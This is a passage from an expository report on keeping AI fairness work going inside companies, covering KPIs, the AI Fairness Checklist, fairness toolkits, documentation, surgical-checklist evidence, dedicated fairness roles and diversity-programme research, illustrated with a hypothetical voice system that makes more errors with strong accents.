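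Investors can add to the pressure. A consultant interviewed by Ali and colleagues complained that venture capitalists fund products in the hope of a speculative reward. A company that has raised money by promising a product has to build it, even if it works poorly or nobody needs it.

An engineer who objects at a small firm also has fewer options. Widder and colleagues found that moving to another project was typically possible only at organisations with many products or clients. But a founder who cares about fairness can change the whole company's priorities without persuading layers of executives, so the work can start quickly. It may then depend on the founder as heavily as it would depend on an advocate elsewhere.

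People at larger firms can also fear for their company's survival. The software engineer in the 2020 study who was paid "to go fast" also said that if the company took three years over a product, "We will die." The engineer's employer had a formal privacy review, so it was probably not a start-up.

Research on small firms is sparse. The smallest company in the study by Ali and colleagues had about 6,000 employees. Boufaied and colleagues found that most of their participants worked in teams of four to twelve, but they did not systematically record company size, and a small team can belong to a very large company. Of the 108 survey respondents who told Widder and colleagues their firm's size, 42 worked at firms with fewer than 100 people, though their concerns were mostly not about fairness in AI. These studies do not measure whether the pressure to survive limits fairness work most in start-ups,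 though it is reasonable to think so.

### Putting fairness into KPIs and performance reviews

If fairness work loses out because it does not count towards anyone's targets, an obvious remedy is to include it in them. Two product or program managers in the study by Madaio and colleagues argued for this. One said that fairness work would not move "any of the top-line metrics", which made it hard to justify the resources. The other imagined a vice-president who reviewed a list of product managers each quarter, marked green, yellow or red for fairness, and could ask why somebody was red and help them to prioritise.

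Such a list would shift risk from the person who objects to a release to the manager who ignores fairness, because the manager would have to explain a red mark to a superior. The arrangement could also outlast the advocate who proposed it, because the vice-president would expect the list next quarter whoever was in the job.

Ali and colleagues point out that companies tend to evaluate and promote individuals based on what they contribute to the main metrics. If only the product manager has a fairness KPI, an engineer who spends two weeks on an accent test may still get no credit for it at their own performance review. Dave was once told that getting the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric for fairness "would have just changed everything". This was a prediction, as were the product managers' proposals. None of them described working under such a KPI.

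The main objection is that people will game the target. One of the same two managers wanted the metrics to include fairness, but warned that a numerical threshold "becomes easy to game, without making things more fair". Another participant in the study, a data scientist or machine-learning engineer, thought companies already rewarded product managers for appearing to have done the right thing.

In the voice system example, gaming a target might take little effort. Suppose the company sets a target error rate of 8% for group B. Half of the group's 2,000 callers have a mild accent and an error rate of 6%, while the other half have a strong accent and an error rate of 24%, so the group's average is 15%. If the team draws 90% of its test callers from the half with mild accents, the measured rate will be 7.8%, and the manager will be marked as meeting the target although the system has not changed.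 This could happen without any dishonesty, since people with mild accents may be easier to recruit.

Even a test run honestly can mislead if the sample is small. With 200 callers from group B in each test, a manager who cut the true error rate from 15% to 12% might see the measured rate go up. Having someone outside the team choose a large test sample would help with both problems, but it would cost money.

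Setting the target is also difficult. When ethics workers introduced engineers to fairness toolkits, some engineers asked which threshold they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. Ali and colleagues worry that searching for a measurable goal can take up time that staff could have spent improving the systems.

A company might avoid these difficulties by counting activities instead, such as completed reviews or documents. Deng and colleagues report that companies increasingly use documentation in responsible AI work, and it is easy to check whether a document exists. But teams could then follow the policy without making their products fairer. A product manager could earn a green mark for a document that accurately records a 15% error rate for group B and have no obligation to reduce it.

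## Checklists, documentation and tools

A written process is meant to ensure that fairness work happens even when no advocate asks for it. It sets a time for the work, lists what the team should look at and records what the team decided. If the voice company's launch plan included the line "measure the error rate for each accent", no engineer would have to ask for the test and risk annoying colleagues. The line would also stay in the plan after the engineer who proposed it left.

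Many participants in the 2020 study hoped for something like this. One told Madaio and colleagues that people at an engineering company will "optimize for" whatever process the company establishes. Several compared a checklist to the "big red button" of software security, which lets anybody call a halt.

### Six stages and their pause points

Other organisations had already published ethics checklists for AI, but practitioners had helped to design few of them. Most consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the team had a process for assessing its product's risks. Madaio and colleagues published the version that came out of their workshops as *AI Fairness Checklist*, which divides a system's life into six stages. It suggests "pause points" for each stage, which are existing meetings where development stops for a decision and the team could also go through the fairness items. Most participants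 could name such a meeting for every stage.

| Stage | Suggested pause points | Some of the team's tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Envision | Early planning meetings, approval of the product | Ask whom the system could harm and whether it should exist at all |
| Define | Specification and design reviews | Choose the data, the fairness criteria and the acceptable deviation from them |
| Prototype | Code reviews, go/no-go discussions | Test the criteria and try the system with different groups of users |
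| Build | Code reviews, release reviews | Repeat the tests on the production version |
| Launch | Final review before release | Set up ways to handle complaints and withdraw the system |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Keep testing, and revisit the earlier stages |

The items build on each other. In the Define stage, the team writes down its fairness criteria, how it will test them and how far the results may deviate. In the Prototype stage, it runs those tests and revises the system if it fails them. If the team cannot fix the problem, it should record why, make contingency plans and consider abandoning the system. Even a system that passes should go through trials with different groups of users, because the trials may reveal harms that the criteria do not cover.

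At the design review, the voice company's team might decide that no accent group's error rate may exceed the overall rate by more than three percentage points. It would then order enough recordings of group B to check. The prototype, with an error rate of 15% for group B against 7% overall, would fail this test long before launch. Under the Evolve items, the team would also repeat the test after release, and could catch a new model version that improved the overall rate but made group B's worse.

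### Prompts instead of pass marks

The team in this example set the three-point limit itself. The checklist contains no pass marks, and its preamble warns that completing the items will not guarantee fairness. Items use verbs such as "scrutinize" and "consider" because Madaio and colleagues wanted to start discussions that might not otherwise happen.

They reasoned that fairness lacks the settled procedures of flying or surgery. A checklist can remind a pilot of a step that every pilot agrees is necessary, but no list of steps makes an AI system fair, because people disagree about what fairness requires and the harms depend on where and how people use the product. Structural engineering seemed a closer model because its checklists ensure that the people responsible for a building have met and discussed its risks, including some that nobody could have listed in advance. There is little research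 on whether those checklists work.

When a checklist has no pass marks, a tick beside "scrutinize" looks the same whether the team talked for two hours or two minutes. A team under pressure could also choose a limit it already meets. If the voice team allowed a deviation of ten points instead of three, group B's 15% would pass, though the limit would at least be in writing, where a colleague could challenge it.

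### What practitioners wanted, and what they feared

Participants felt strongly that a fairness checklist had to fit the way their teams already worked, so Madaio and colleagues arranged theirs by stage of work rather than by ethical principle. Items on asking for the views of people the system might harm, and on monitoring fairness after release, fitted badly. Most participants thought getting those views would be difficult because their teams lacked the resources or suitable research methods. The researchers kept both kinds of item, hoping that teams would use them to press for change. This seems right, because a checklist that fitted perfectly would probably list only what teams already did.

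Participants also wanted help carrying out the checklist items. A software engineer praised privacy forms that came with one or two rows filled in as examples. Describing a dataset's limits particularly worried teams whose data came from a supplier, arrived in a continuous stream or was inaccessible to staff. Others stressed that each team would have to customise the checklist. Consultants, for instance, wondered how to monitor a system after handing it over to a client.

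Several participants feared box-ticking. One suspected that "highly procedural processes" would lead to an equally procedural idea of fairness. Another remembered people ticking every item on security checklists and wrongly assuming that they were safe. Their concern was symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts structures that look like compliance without changing what it does.

Even people acting in good faith can reduce a checklist to box-ticking. Airlines already used checklists widely in the 1980s, when misuse of them led to several well-known crashes. Researchers found that pilots skipped or combined items that seemed to repeat other checks. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. People are more likely to skip items that make no sense in their own work, so customising a fairness checklist may lead them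 to skip fewer items, as well as making it more convenient.

### The work of adapting a checklist

In their 2024 follow-up, Madaio and colleagues studied what customising the checklist involves. In interviews of about an hour, the 13 participants described a recent project, edited the checklist to suit their work while thinking aloud, and sketched how the adaptation had happened or might happen in their team. Only four had used an ethics checklist before, so most of the findings concern what participants expected to do.

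A team first had to decide which items to keep, change or drop, and to add rules from its own field, such as US privacy law on health records. A data science manager who had used a different ethics checklist did this during a half-day kick-off or in a separate meeting. The team then had to fit the items into its existing reviews and software. One participant, who worked on policy and risk, preferred to add fairness questions to privacy reviews because colleagues had "review fatigue". That would give the questions a secure place in the schedule, but the researchers warn that fairness may then be overlooked among privacy concerns. Others wanted the items in the software their teams used to plan and build products, but some companies' in-house tools could not easily accommodate them.

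Turning prompts into tasks also took considerable effort. The policy specialist loved an item about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. At the voice company, somebody would have to turn "scrutinize datasets" into "record 500 more callers with strong accents by March", then decide which other task could wait.

Participants mostly expected product, project or program managers to lead the work of adapting the checklist, since these managers already handled legal and compliance requirements. The managers would need data scientists to tell them which items applied. Far fewer participants mentioned outside experts, though one who worked on health systems wanted to involve clinicians, nurses and even billing staff. Once a team had adapted the checklist, it was often unclear who should judge whether an item was complete.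 One product manager wanted a trained adviser to review the answers, but most participants felt that no colleague had enough expertise.

The effort could be worthwhile. The data science manager said that an early discussion of whether a model should include race or gender saved time later, because the team could refer back to it. Another participant thought that the main result of following a checklist was the awareness people gained after doing it a few times.

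That awareness is lost when the people who have it leave, which limits how far a checklist can make fairness work last. With a checklist, a team relies less on one person to raise fairness, but it comes to rely more on whoever adapts the list. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that modified a documentation template for one dataset, then reused the modified version for another that seemed similar. It lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the second dataset. A new product manager who inherits a tailored checklist could make the same mistake if they don't know what their predecessor removed.

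Adaptation is also harder for a team that builds its product on a language model from another company. That company has already made many of the choices in the Define stage, and it may not reveal what data it used.

### Fairness toolkits

Engineers can measure a gap with a fairness toolkit, a software package that calculates fairness metrics and offers methods for reducing gaps. Two of the best known, both free, are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360. By 2022, the IBM toolkit included nine correction methods and more than 70 metrics. A toolkit makes a test quicker to run and easier to hand over, but somebody still has to choose among the metrics.

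Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners try both toolkits for the first time. The task was to predict which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes, without considering whether other data might act as a substitute for them. In the voice system, deleting the accent labels would leave the accents in the recordings and remove the means of measuring the gap.

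The software also influenced how people framed the problem. Seven participants set out to predict a number, such as a grade. Five switched to predicting a category, such as "needs help" or "does not", after seeing that the toolkits supported this better. Most participants copied example code, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute might imply.

The participants were beginners with about half an hour to explore the software, so some haste was natural. However, they said they would take the same shortcuts at work, and 14 of the 24 people who answered a question in the accompanying survey said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Of the 31 who answered another question, only five said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, while 15 said it had none and 11 were unsure.

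For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners, ten of whom had no practical experience with fairness methods. These ten planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital, took a tutorial on one of two fairness toolkits, then planned a second model to predict how much medical care people would use. Before the tutorial, they did not think about fairness on their own. Afterwards, they began to discuss unfair outputs and how to reduce them. The toolkit may not explain all of this change, because the interviewers' questions also drew attention to fairness. One participant said the discussion as a whole had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had.

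Twelve of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically, running every metric and accepting a model once it reached certain, often arbitrary, values. Six of the ten newcomers did this, as did four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 most experienced. By contrast, all ten participants who had learned about fairness by talking with researchers or with colleagues from other fields chose methods to suit the case. Which toolkit people used made no notable difference. This suggests that training and discussion matter more than the choice of software, though people who seek out such discussions may be more careful to begin with.

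Toolkits have spread since then. According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, few practitioners knew about them before 2022, while studies since 2023 describe people who use them in their daily work and adapt them. Misuse has persisted, and a 2025 study found practitioners who did not understand crucial differences between common metrics. In *Harmful Impacts of ML*, Balayn (2025) also found no common standard in developers' concerns and practices.

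In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) investigated why some practitioners adopt fairness toolkits. They analysed 181 survey responses and tested six possible influences, including ease of use, colleagues' opinions and organisational support. The main influences were habit and the expectation that a toolkit would work well. This fits the idea of building fairness tests into a team's routine, but it is weak evidence that a routine makes the work last, because people who often use a toolkit will naturally report a habit of using it.

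### Documentation

A measurement is of little use to a successor who does not know how the team made it. If the voice team's only record read "group B: 15%", a newcomer could not repeat the test, because they would not know how strong the callers' accents were or what counted as an error. Two common forms of documentation are the datasheet, which describes a dataset's origin and limits, and the model card, which describes a model. The fairness checklist recommends both at the Prototype stage.

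Deng and colleagues found in their review that such records were often missing between 2018 and 2022, because few organisations saw the need for them or rewarded people for writing them. In one field study, poor notes on how a team had chosen its metrics left later results ambiguous. More recent studies describe routine documentation, often by specialists, and some companies keep internal databases of user-reported failures. In several studies, documentation for continuous evaluation counts towards some practitioners' KPIs.

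Standards still vary between teams, and it may be unclear whose job the documentation is. Models can also change faster than anyone updates the records.

### The evidence from surgery

None of these studies measured whether a checklist made an AI system fairer. The designers of the fairness checklist drew on surgery, where the effects of checklists have been measured. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams went through it before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room.

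Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Both studies compared results before and after hospitals introduced the checklist.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
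| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

At the eight hospitals, deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third. In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation. The checklist may still have had some effect in Ontario, since the result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, but a halving is very unlikely.

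Part of the explanation may be that Ontario's patients were already less likely to die. At the four hospitals in high-income countries in the 2009 study, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. The eight in the 2009 study had local leaders, training and researchers who tracked whether teams carried out six basic safety steps. Even then, teams completed all six in only 57% of operations, up from 34%. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, which doesn't show whether teams talked through the list or only ticked it. Urbach and colleagues did not observe operations, so box-ticking is only a plausible explanation. The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, so its hospitals might have improved anyway, or because staff knew researchers were watching.

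This contrast is a good reason to distrust adoption figures for fairness checklists. If every team in a company completes the checklist, the results could resemble either those in the eight hospitals or those in Ontario. Some evidence from surgery also suggests that checklists help people speak up. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after a surgical checklist was introduced, and surgeons were more likely to listen. They also cite a review that found surgical checklists worked better when staff had helped design and introduce them.

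The surgical figures are no basis for predicting how much a fairness checklist would achieve. A surgical team completes short, mostly uncontroversial steps within hours, beside the patient, whereas an AI team discusses contested questions over months and may never meet the people its system fails. Hospitals also record deaths whether or not they use a checklist, which made the before-and-after comparisons possible. A company that first measures error rates by group when it adopts a checklist has no earlier figures to compare with the new ones.

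## Dedicated roles and teams

Even with a good checklist, somebody has to adapt it, find the data, repeat the tests and press colleagues for answers. In many companies a volunteer has done this alongside another job. The alternative is a dedicated role, a paid post whose official duties include fairness or responsible AI work.

### What changes when fairness is somebody's job

The most obvious gain is time. Suppose testing one version of the voice system on every accent group takes six working days, and the company releases four versions a year. Testing then takes 24 days a year, or about a tenth of a full-time job. An engineer who can spare half a day a month has only six days, enough for one version. If the company makes the tests part of the engineer's official duties, the engineer no longer has to find the other 18 days by working evenings or delaying work that a manager is waiting for.

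A dedicated role also gives its holder a recognised reason to ask questions. A product manager may wonder why an engineer from another team wants to see group B's error rate, but is less likely to question the same request from the company's fairness lead. However, the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had found that a mandate to ask is weaker than the authority to insist.

The difference between volunteer work and a dedicated role probably matters most when someone leaves. When an engineer who volunteers on fairness leaves, the company only has an engineering vacancy to fill, so the fairness work can end without anyone deciding to end it. A departing fairness lead leaves an empty post with a job description, and perhaps some files. The company might still abolish the post, but someone would have to make that decision. Even if it keeps the post, it will lose the lead's method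 if the lead never wrote it down.

A dedicated fairness role or team also gives colleagues someone to tell about problems. Without one, a call-centre supervisor who notices that callers with one accent keep hanging up may not know which engineer to tell.

### Volunteers and official posts in 19 organisations

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied how organisations support or hinder responsible AI work. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, whom they found through referrals. Every interviewee worked closely with product, policy or legal teams on something that directly affected a machine-learning product. The researchers excluded people whose jobs were purely research. Interviewees' jobs ranged from engineering and law to marketing and human resources, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States. The researchers recorded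 only 11 interviews and relied on notes for the rest.

Eleven of the 26 volunteered their time, and the other 15 had official roles in responsible AI. Fourteen worked alone, so at least three of them must have had official roles.

Eight of the 15 had come from outside the organisation and seven had moved from other jobs within it, most often project management. Most of the 15 said they benefited from being able to shape their own role. This freedom probably suits the first person in a post better than the second, who may take over a job that only their predecessor understood.

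The volunteers had less support. Many who helped one interviewee's team struggled to explain the work in their performance evaluations. Another interviewee, who raised algorithmic unfairness at work, repeatedly faced the question "Whose job is this?" In several cases, an organisation set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models headed for release. Some of these volunteers risked their careers.

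Volunteering can lead to a dedicated team, but not reliably, because the organisation waits for employees to prove the need in their own time. If nobody volunteers, or the first model that volunteers examine has no fairness problems, the organisation may never create the team.

### Three states and four questions

Rakova and colleagues sorted what interviewees told them into three states. "Prevalent" practices were the ones they described most often, and "emerging" practices were less common. The "aspirational" state is what they described when asked about an ideal future. The researchers then compared the states on four questions they think every organisation has to answer.

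| Question | Prevalent | Emerging | Aspirational |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When and how do we act? | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Before problems become public | With frameworks for anticipating risks |
| How do we measure success? | Poorly informed arguments about trade-offs with performance | Organisation-wide metrics and processes for evaluating projects | Effects on society count as results |
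| What internal structures do we rely on? | Unclear roles, so work falls between them | Support added on top of existing structures | Responsible AI work is part of every product process |
| How do we resolve tensions? | Incentives conflict with the stated mission | Rigid incentives discourage people from dealing with tensions | Decisions at all levels follow the organisation's values |

In the prevalent state, the voice company would learn about the problem affecting group B from a newspaper, and several departments would each assume another was handling it. In the emerging state, the product team would have to report error rates by accent to a review board before release. In the aspirational state, testing by accent would be a normal part of building the system, and specialists could spend their time improving the tests instead of arguing for them.

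Moving from one column to the next is not always an improvement. In the last row, the emerging practice is a new obstacle. Some organisations had formal incentives so rigid that research and product teams struggled to justify work on responsible AI. Rakova and colleagues conclude that an organisation can become more structured while moving further from what its practitioners want.

They also point out that, in the prevalent state, a single employee who wants to work on fairness may have to do their official job, do the fairness work, redesign the processes around it and persuade colleagues to adopt the new processes. In the aspirational state, the redesigning and persuading would be full-time jobs for people trained in them. One practitioner also suggested an operations role to make sure assessments continue after a system's release, when many teams stop checking.

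The labels summarise 26 interviews, so "prevalent" does not measure the share of companies, and the aspirational column lists wishes that nobody had tested. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, about a year after the interviews. Rakova and colleagues do not say how many had left, whether they were volunteers or held official posts, or what became of their work. Those details would have allowed a more useful comparison, as a first test of whether official posts make fairness work last.

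### "Ethics owners" and where they sit

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied people further up the hierarchy. They combined their own fieldwork in the industry with interviews of 17 people from well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. All but two of the interviewees were team leaders or principals whose jobs included some responsibility for ethics. Metcalf and colleagues call such people "ethics owners".

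In corporate language, the owner of a project oversees it across departments but is typically not the only person responsible for it. The owner of fairness at the voice company would make sure that the speech engineers, data buyers and customer-service managers each did their part, but would not retrain the model personally.

Companies found it hard to decide where an ethics owner belonged, since legal, policy, safety, content moderation, research and product design all seemed related to the job. They also disagreed about whether the owner should report to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technology officer, or an outward-facing one, such as the chief legal counsel. This choice probably affects which problems the owner sees. Someone in the legal department may hear about a complaint before the engineers do but miss the meeting where the engineers choose the training data. Someone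 under the chief technology officer may attend that meeting but will report to the person whose launches they have to question.

One interviewee said that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics moves from engineering and data science managers to boards, senior executives and general counsels. That could help the work to last, since a board is less likely than an engineering manager to forget it after a reorganisation. But the interviewee thought these leaders mainly cared about protecting the company from risk, so a gap that harms one group without exposing the company to lawsuits or bad publicity might get little attention.

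Metcalf and colleagues think three beliefs common in the technology industry limit what ethics owners can do. One is meritocracy, the idea that talented engineers are the best judges of their products' ethics. Another is technological solutionism, the idea that a better tool can fix an ethical problem. The last is market fundamentalism, which limits ethics to what customers and investors will reward. Ethics owners who work within these beliefs will tend to produce toolkits, checklists and training for engineers, because colleagues readily accept them. A senior leader in one research division said that people would ignore a process they saw as a roadblock, "because they don't have to".

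People may take a finished procedure as a sign that ethics "has been done". This worry is reasonable when an owner's success depends on colleagues' approval, but 17 interviews cannot show how often it happens. Metcalf and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether these roles would make companies more ethical.

### Who fills the gaps between jobs

Fairness work can also fail when people do their own jobs but nobody combines what they learn. Data scientists tend to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers hear from its users. A data scientist may report a small difference in an average without knowing that a designer has a folder of complaints about the same fault.

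In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), Deng, Yildirim and colleagues asked who makes these connections. They held 17 interviews and five workshops with 23 practitioners in total, from 17 companies. Six were data scientists, six worked on user experience, and the others were product managers, engineers, research scientists and subject experts. All had worked with other departments on fairness.

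Fairness work usually fell to whoever cared enough to do it. One product manager used some regular team meetings to have everyone review the model's false positives and false negatives for their product together. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through realistic cases. Deng and colleagues call this work "bridging" and found that it often went beyond people's job descriptions.

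A machine-learning engineer at a small consultancy wrote an introduction to AI fairness in their spare time because colleagues kept asking the same questions. The company later made it standard reading for new employees. The guide could preserve the engineer's knowledge for a while after they left, but research moved so quickly that it sometimes needed several major revisions in a week, and managers usually overlooked this work. If the engineer left and nobody took over the guide, the company would go on teaching new staff from an increasingly outdated document.

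A data scientist at a larger company found a way to get fairness questions into a compulsory process. The company had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist, but every product team already had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launch, so a colleague suggested adding the fairness questions to it. Other teams then got in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too.

Deng and colleagues call this tactic "piggybacking". Everyone who had used privacy procedures this way worked for a company with at least 25,000 employees, so smaller firms may not be able to do the same. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement could last and wanted senior leaders to provide resources for fairness itself.

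Some colleagues took advantage of the people who filled the gaps. A research scientist described engineers and data scientists walking out of meetings and leaving someone else to turn the discussion into working principles. Deng and colleagues suggest that companies should create more formal roles and teams for fairness, and count this hidden work in performance measures. The study cannot show that these changes would help, because it did not compare companies with and without such roles. Its participants had also already taken on fairness work, so it provides little evidence about companies where nobody fills the gaps.

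### Four ways to organise the work

A company that pays for fairness work also has to decide where in the organisation to put the people who do it. None of these interview studies compares the options directly, so the comparison below is based partly on interviewees' accounts and partly on reasoning.

| Arrangement | What it needs | How it tends to break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteer network | Keen people in enough teams, and managers who tolerate the hours | Deadlines use up the spare time, and nobody replaces members who leave |
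| Central team | A budget, a senior sponsor and early sight of new products | It has too many products to cover, and teams avoid it or call it too late |
| Staff embedded in product teams | A trained person in each team, with protected time | Their managers give them other work, and each team sets its own standard |
| Central office with embedded contacts | Money for both, and a written division of duties | Each side assumes that the other has done the check |

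A volunteer network costs little, can start quickly, and can reach parts of a company that executives have overlooked. But it covers only the teams that happen to have a volunteer, and its members are likely to be busiest just before a launch, when fairness tests matter most.

A central team can build up expertise and keep its records in one place. Its main difficulty is scale. Suppose the voice company grows to 40 products, each of which needs 24 days of testing a year, for a total of 960 days. Three full-time specialists have about 660 working days between them, enough for 27 products even if they do no other work, so they will have to leave some products out.

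Another difficulty is that a central team works at a distance from individual products. Moss and Metcalf (2020) observe in *Ethics Owners* that technology companies are good at solutions that scale, while the harms depend on very specific contexts. A central team with 40 products will want one test that works for all of them, but an accent test designed for customer-service calls may miss the errors that matter in a system that takes notes for doctors. A central team can also produce good material that staff feel free to ignore, as the governance team did at the organisation Nahar and colleagues observed.

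Embedded staff know the product and are more likely to be present when the team chooses its data. The 40 products would still need 960 days of work a year, more than four full-time jobs, but the work would be spread in small amounts over 40 teams, so an executive looking for savings might overlook it. For the same reason, nobody might notice if half of the 40 people stopped doing it. Each of them also reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet and can give a data scientist more urgent work. Deng and colleagues report in their 2026 review that companies often put engineers and data scientists on core model development first, leaving few free for fairness testing.

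The combined arrangement is meant to make up for these weaknesses. The central office designs the basic tests, trains a contact in each product team and keeps the results. The contacts adapt the tests to their products and run them. If a contact leaves, the office still has the old results and can train a successor. If the office shrinks, the contacts still know how to run the tests.

Rakova and colleagues heard about parts of this arrangement, including roles across product groups and roles inside them, and people who had these structures described them as helpful. But the arrangement costs more and needs a clear division of duties. Otherwise the contact may assume the office will spot a bad result, while the office assumes the contact has already dealt with it.

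Any of these arrangements can also have the wrong mix of people. According to the 2026 review, responsible AI teams are often badly understaffed, and design, user-facing and policy roles are especially scarce. For example, a team of three data scientists could measure group B's error rate precisely without speaking to anyone in that group.

### What happened when employers assigned responsibility for diversity

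Much better data exist on a related problem, the small share of women and Black people among managers. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared seven kinds of programme that American employers had used to increase that share. Three gave a person or group responsibility for progress: affirmative action plans (which set yearly goals), diversity committees and full-time diversity staff. Two aimed to reduce managers' bias, one through training and the other by evaluating their record on diversity. The last two, networking and mentoring, aimed to make women and minority employees less isolated.

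Larger private employers in the United States must report the race and sex of their workers, by type of job, to the federal government each year. Kalev and colleagues combined these reports with a telephone survey about which programmes each workplace had used and when they had started and ended. The final sample was 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data for each.

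They then used a method called fixed effects to compare each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme. This removes the effect of constant differences between workplaces, such as a long-standing preference for hiring women. They also controlled for national changes from year to year and for many other influences, including lawsuits, workplace size and the local labour force.

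The table gives the average change in odds over all the years a programme was in place. If 20 of 100 managers are women, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A 10% increase raises the odds to 0.275, which corresponds to between 21 and 22 women.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
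| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Diversity evaluations | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

Committees and full-time staff were the only programmes followed by gains for all three groups. Training was the most common programme after affirmative action plans, yet no group clearly gained from it. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) cite later research that is also discouraging about training. A 2022 review found small or no effects, and in a large field experiment, training reduced some groups' measured bias but did not necessarily reduce discrimination.

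Some of the other programmes also seemed to work better when somebody was responsible for diversity. Training had no clear effect on white women's odds where nobody had that responsibility, but the estimates imply that it raised them by about 7% where somebody did. Mentoring showed a similar pattern for Black women, with a much larger difference.

The percentage increases can make the gains sound bigger than they were. A diversity committee raised Black women's share of managers from 1.4% to 1.8% on average. Full-time diversity staff raised Black men's share from 2.1% to 2.4%.

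Employers also chose their own programmes, so something else may explain part of the result. For example, a new chief executive might appoint a diversity manager and start promoting more women in the same year. Kalev and colleagues looked for signs of such events in the two or three years before adoption, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that had adopted a given programme at some point, and the findings held up. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of cause than any of the interviews, though weaker than an experiment would be.

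### Does the result apply to AI fairness?

Kalev and colleagues explain this result by arguing that when everyone shares responsibility for diversity but it is nobody's main job, managers busy with production and financial targets neglect it. This reasoning fits AI fairness well, because product managers face similar pressure from launch dates and revenue targets. The study is also unusual in following organisations for decades. Workplaces rarely reported ending a programme, which suggests that formal arrangements can last. But the researchers chose workplaces that had been filing reports for years, so they would have missed programmes that disappeared along with the employer.

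Progress can be much harder to measure for a fairness lead than for a diversity manager. A diversity manager in 1985 could count the women in management, compare the figure with last year's, and know that the government would receive the same figure. A fairness lead may first have to choose among conflicting metrics and find out which group each user belongs to. Making someone responsible for fairness may achieve much less if that person cannot tell whether it is improving.

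The remedies differ too. An employer that wants more women in management can change whom it promotes, but a company that wants to close an accent gap may need recordings it does not have or a better model from a supplier it does not control. Anti-discrimination law also applied to these employers throughout the period, while many companies' AI products face less legal pressure. The study is therefore a good reason to assign responsibility rather than rely on training alone, but its percentages cannot be used to predict how much a fairness team would achieve.

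### Whether specialists let everyone else off

Some people worry that a fairness team will make everyone else care less about fairness. An engineer who used to check whether a voice system made more errors with some accents might stop once the company has hired someone to do it. Metcalf and colleagues warn that ethical procedures can backfire and cite *The Hazards of Expert Control*, a 2017 study of chief risk officers and risky derivatives.

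The objection is plausible, but it assumes that engineers were taking responsibility before the specialists arrived, and the 2023 interviews by Deng and colleagues suggest that many were not. The coworkers who walked out of meetings left the work to whoever would do it, and people can leave it to an unpaid volunteer as easily as to a paid team. The diversity study also offers some evidence against the objection. If appointing specialists had generally made other managers stop trying, the share of women and Black managers should have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose. That rise is an average, so specialists may still have become an excuse in some workplaces.

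A company can combine specialists with shared responsibility. The diversity committees brought together people from different departments and levels of management. Kalev and colleagues suggest that the committees may have worked because these members shared responsibility for the goal. The committees needed no extra staff, yet fewer than a fifth of the workplaces had one by 2002.

At the voice company, the product manager could remain responsible for group B's error rate, just as they are for the launch date. The speech engineers would run the accent test, and the fairness lead would maintain the test, check a sample of the results and tell a senior executive when a team had skipped it. The product manager could not then dismiss a 15% error rate as the fairness team's problem. But the lead could report the same skipped test every quarter without anything changing, unless somebody had the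 power to delay the release.

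## Decision rights: who can delay, change or stop a system

A fairness lead who can only report problems depends on others to act on them. Decision rights determine whether anyone has to act, and a reviewer may have some of these rights but not others. At the voice company, the fairness lead might be able to delay a launch if an accent test is missing, but have no say once the team has run the test, however bad the result.

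A company can build these rights into a launch gate, a check that a system must pass before release. The company also needs an escalation path, a set route for taking unresolved concerns to someone with the authority to settle them. Without one, a reviewer and a product manager who disagree have no set way to resolve the dispute before launch.

### From trigger to record

Suppose the voice company writes its rules on a single page. They require a review at least once a year and whenever a team plans a new release, adds a new use or changes the model. If reviews started only when someone suspected a problem, the company would be relying on advocates again.

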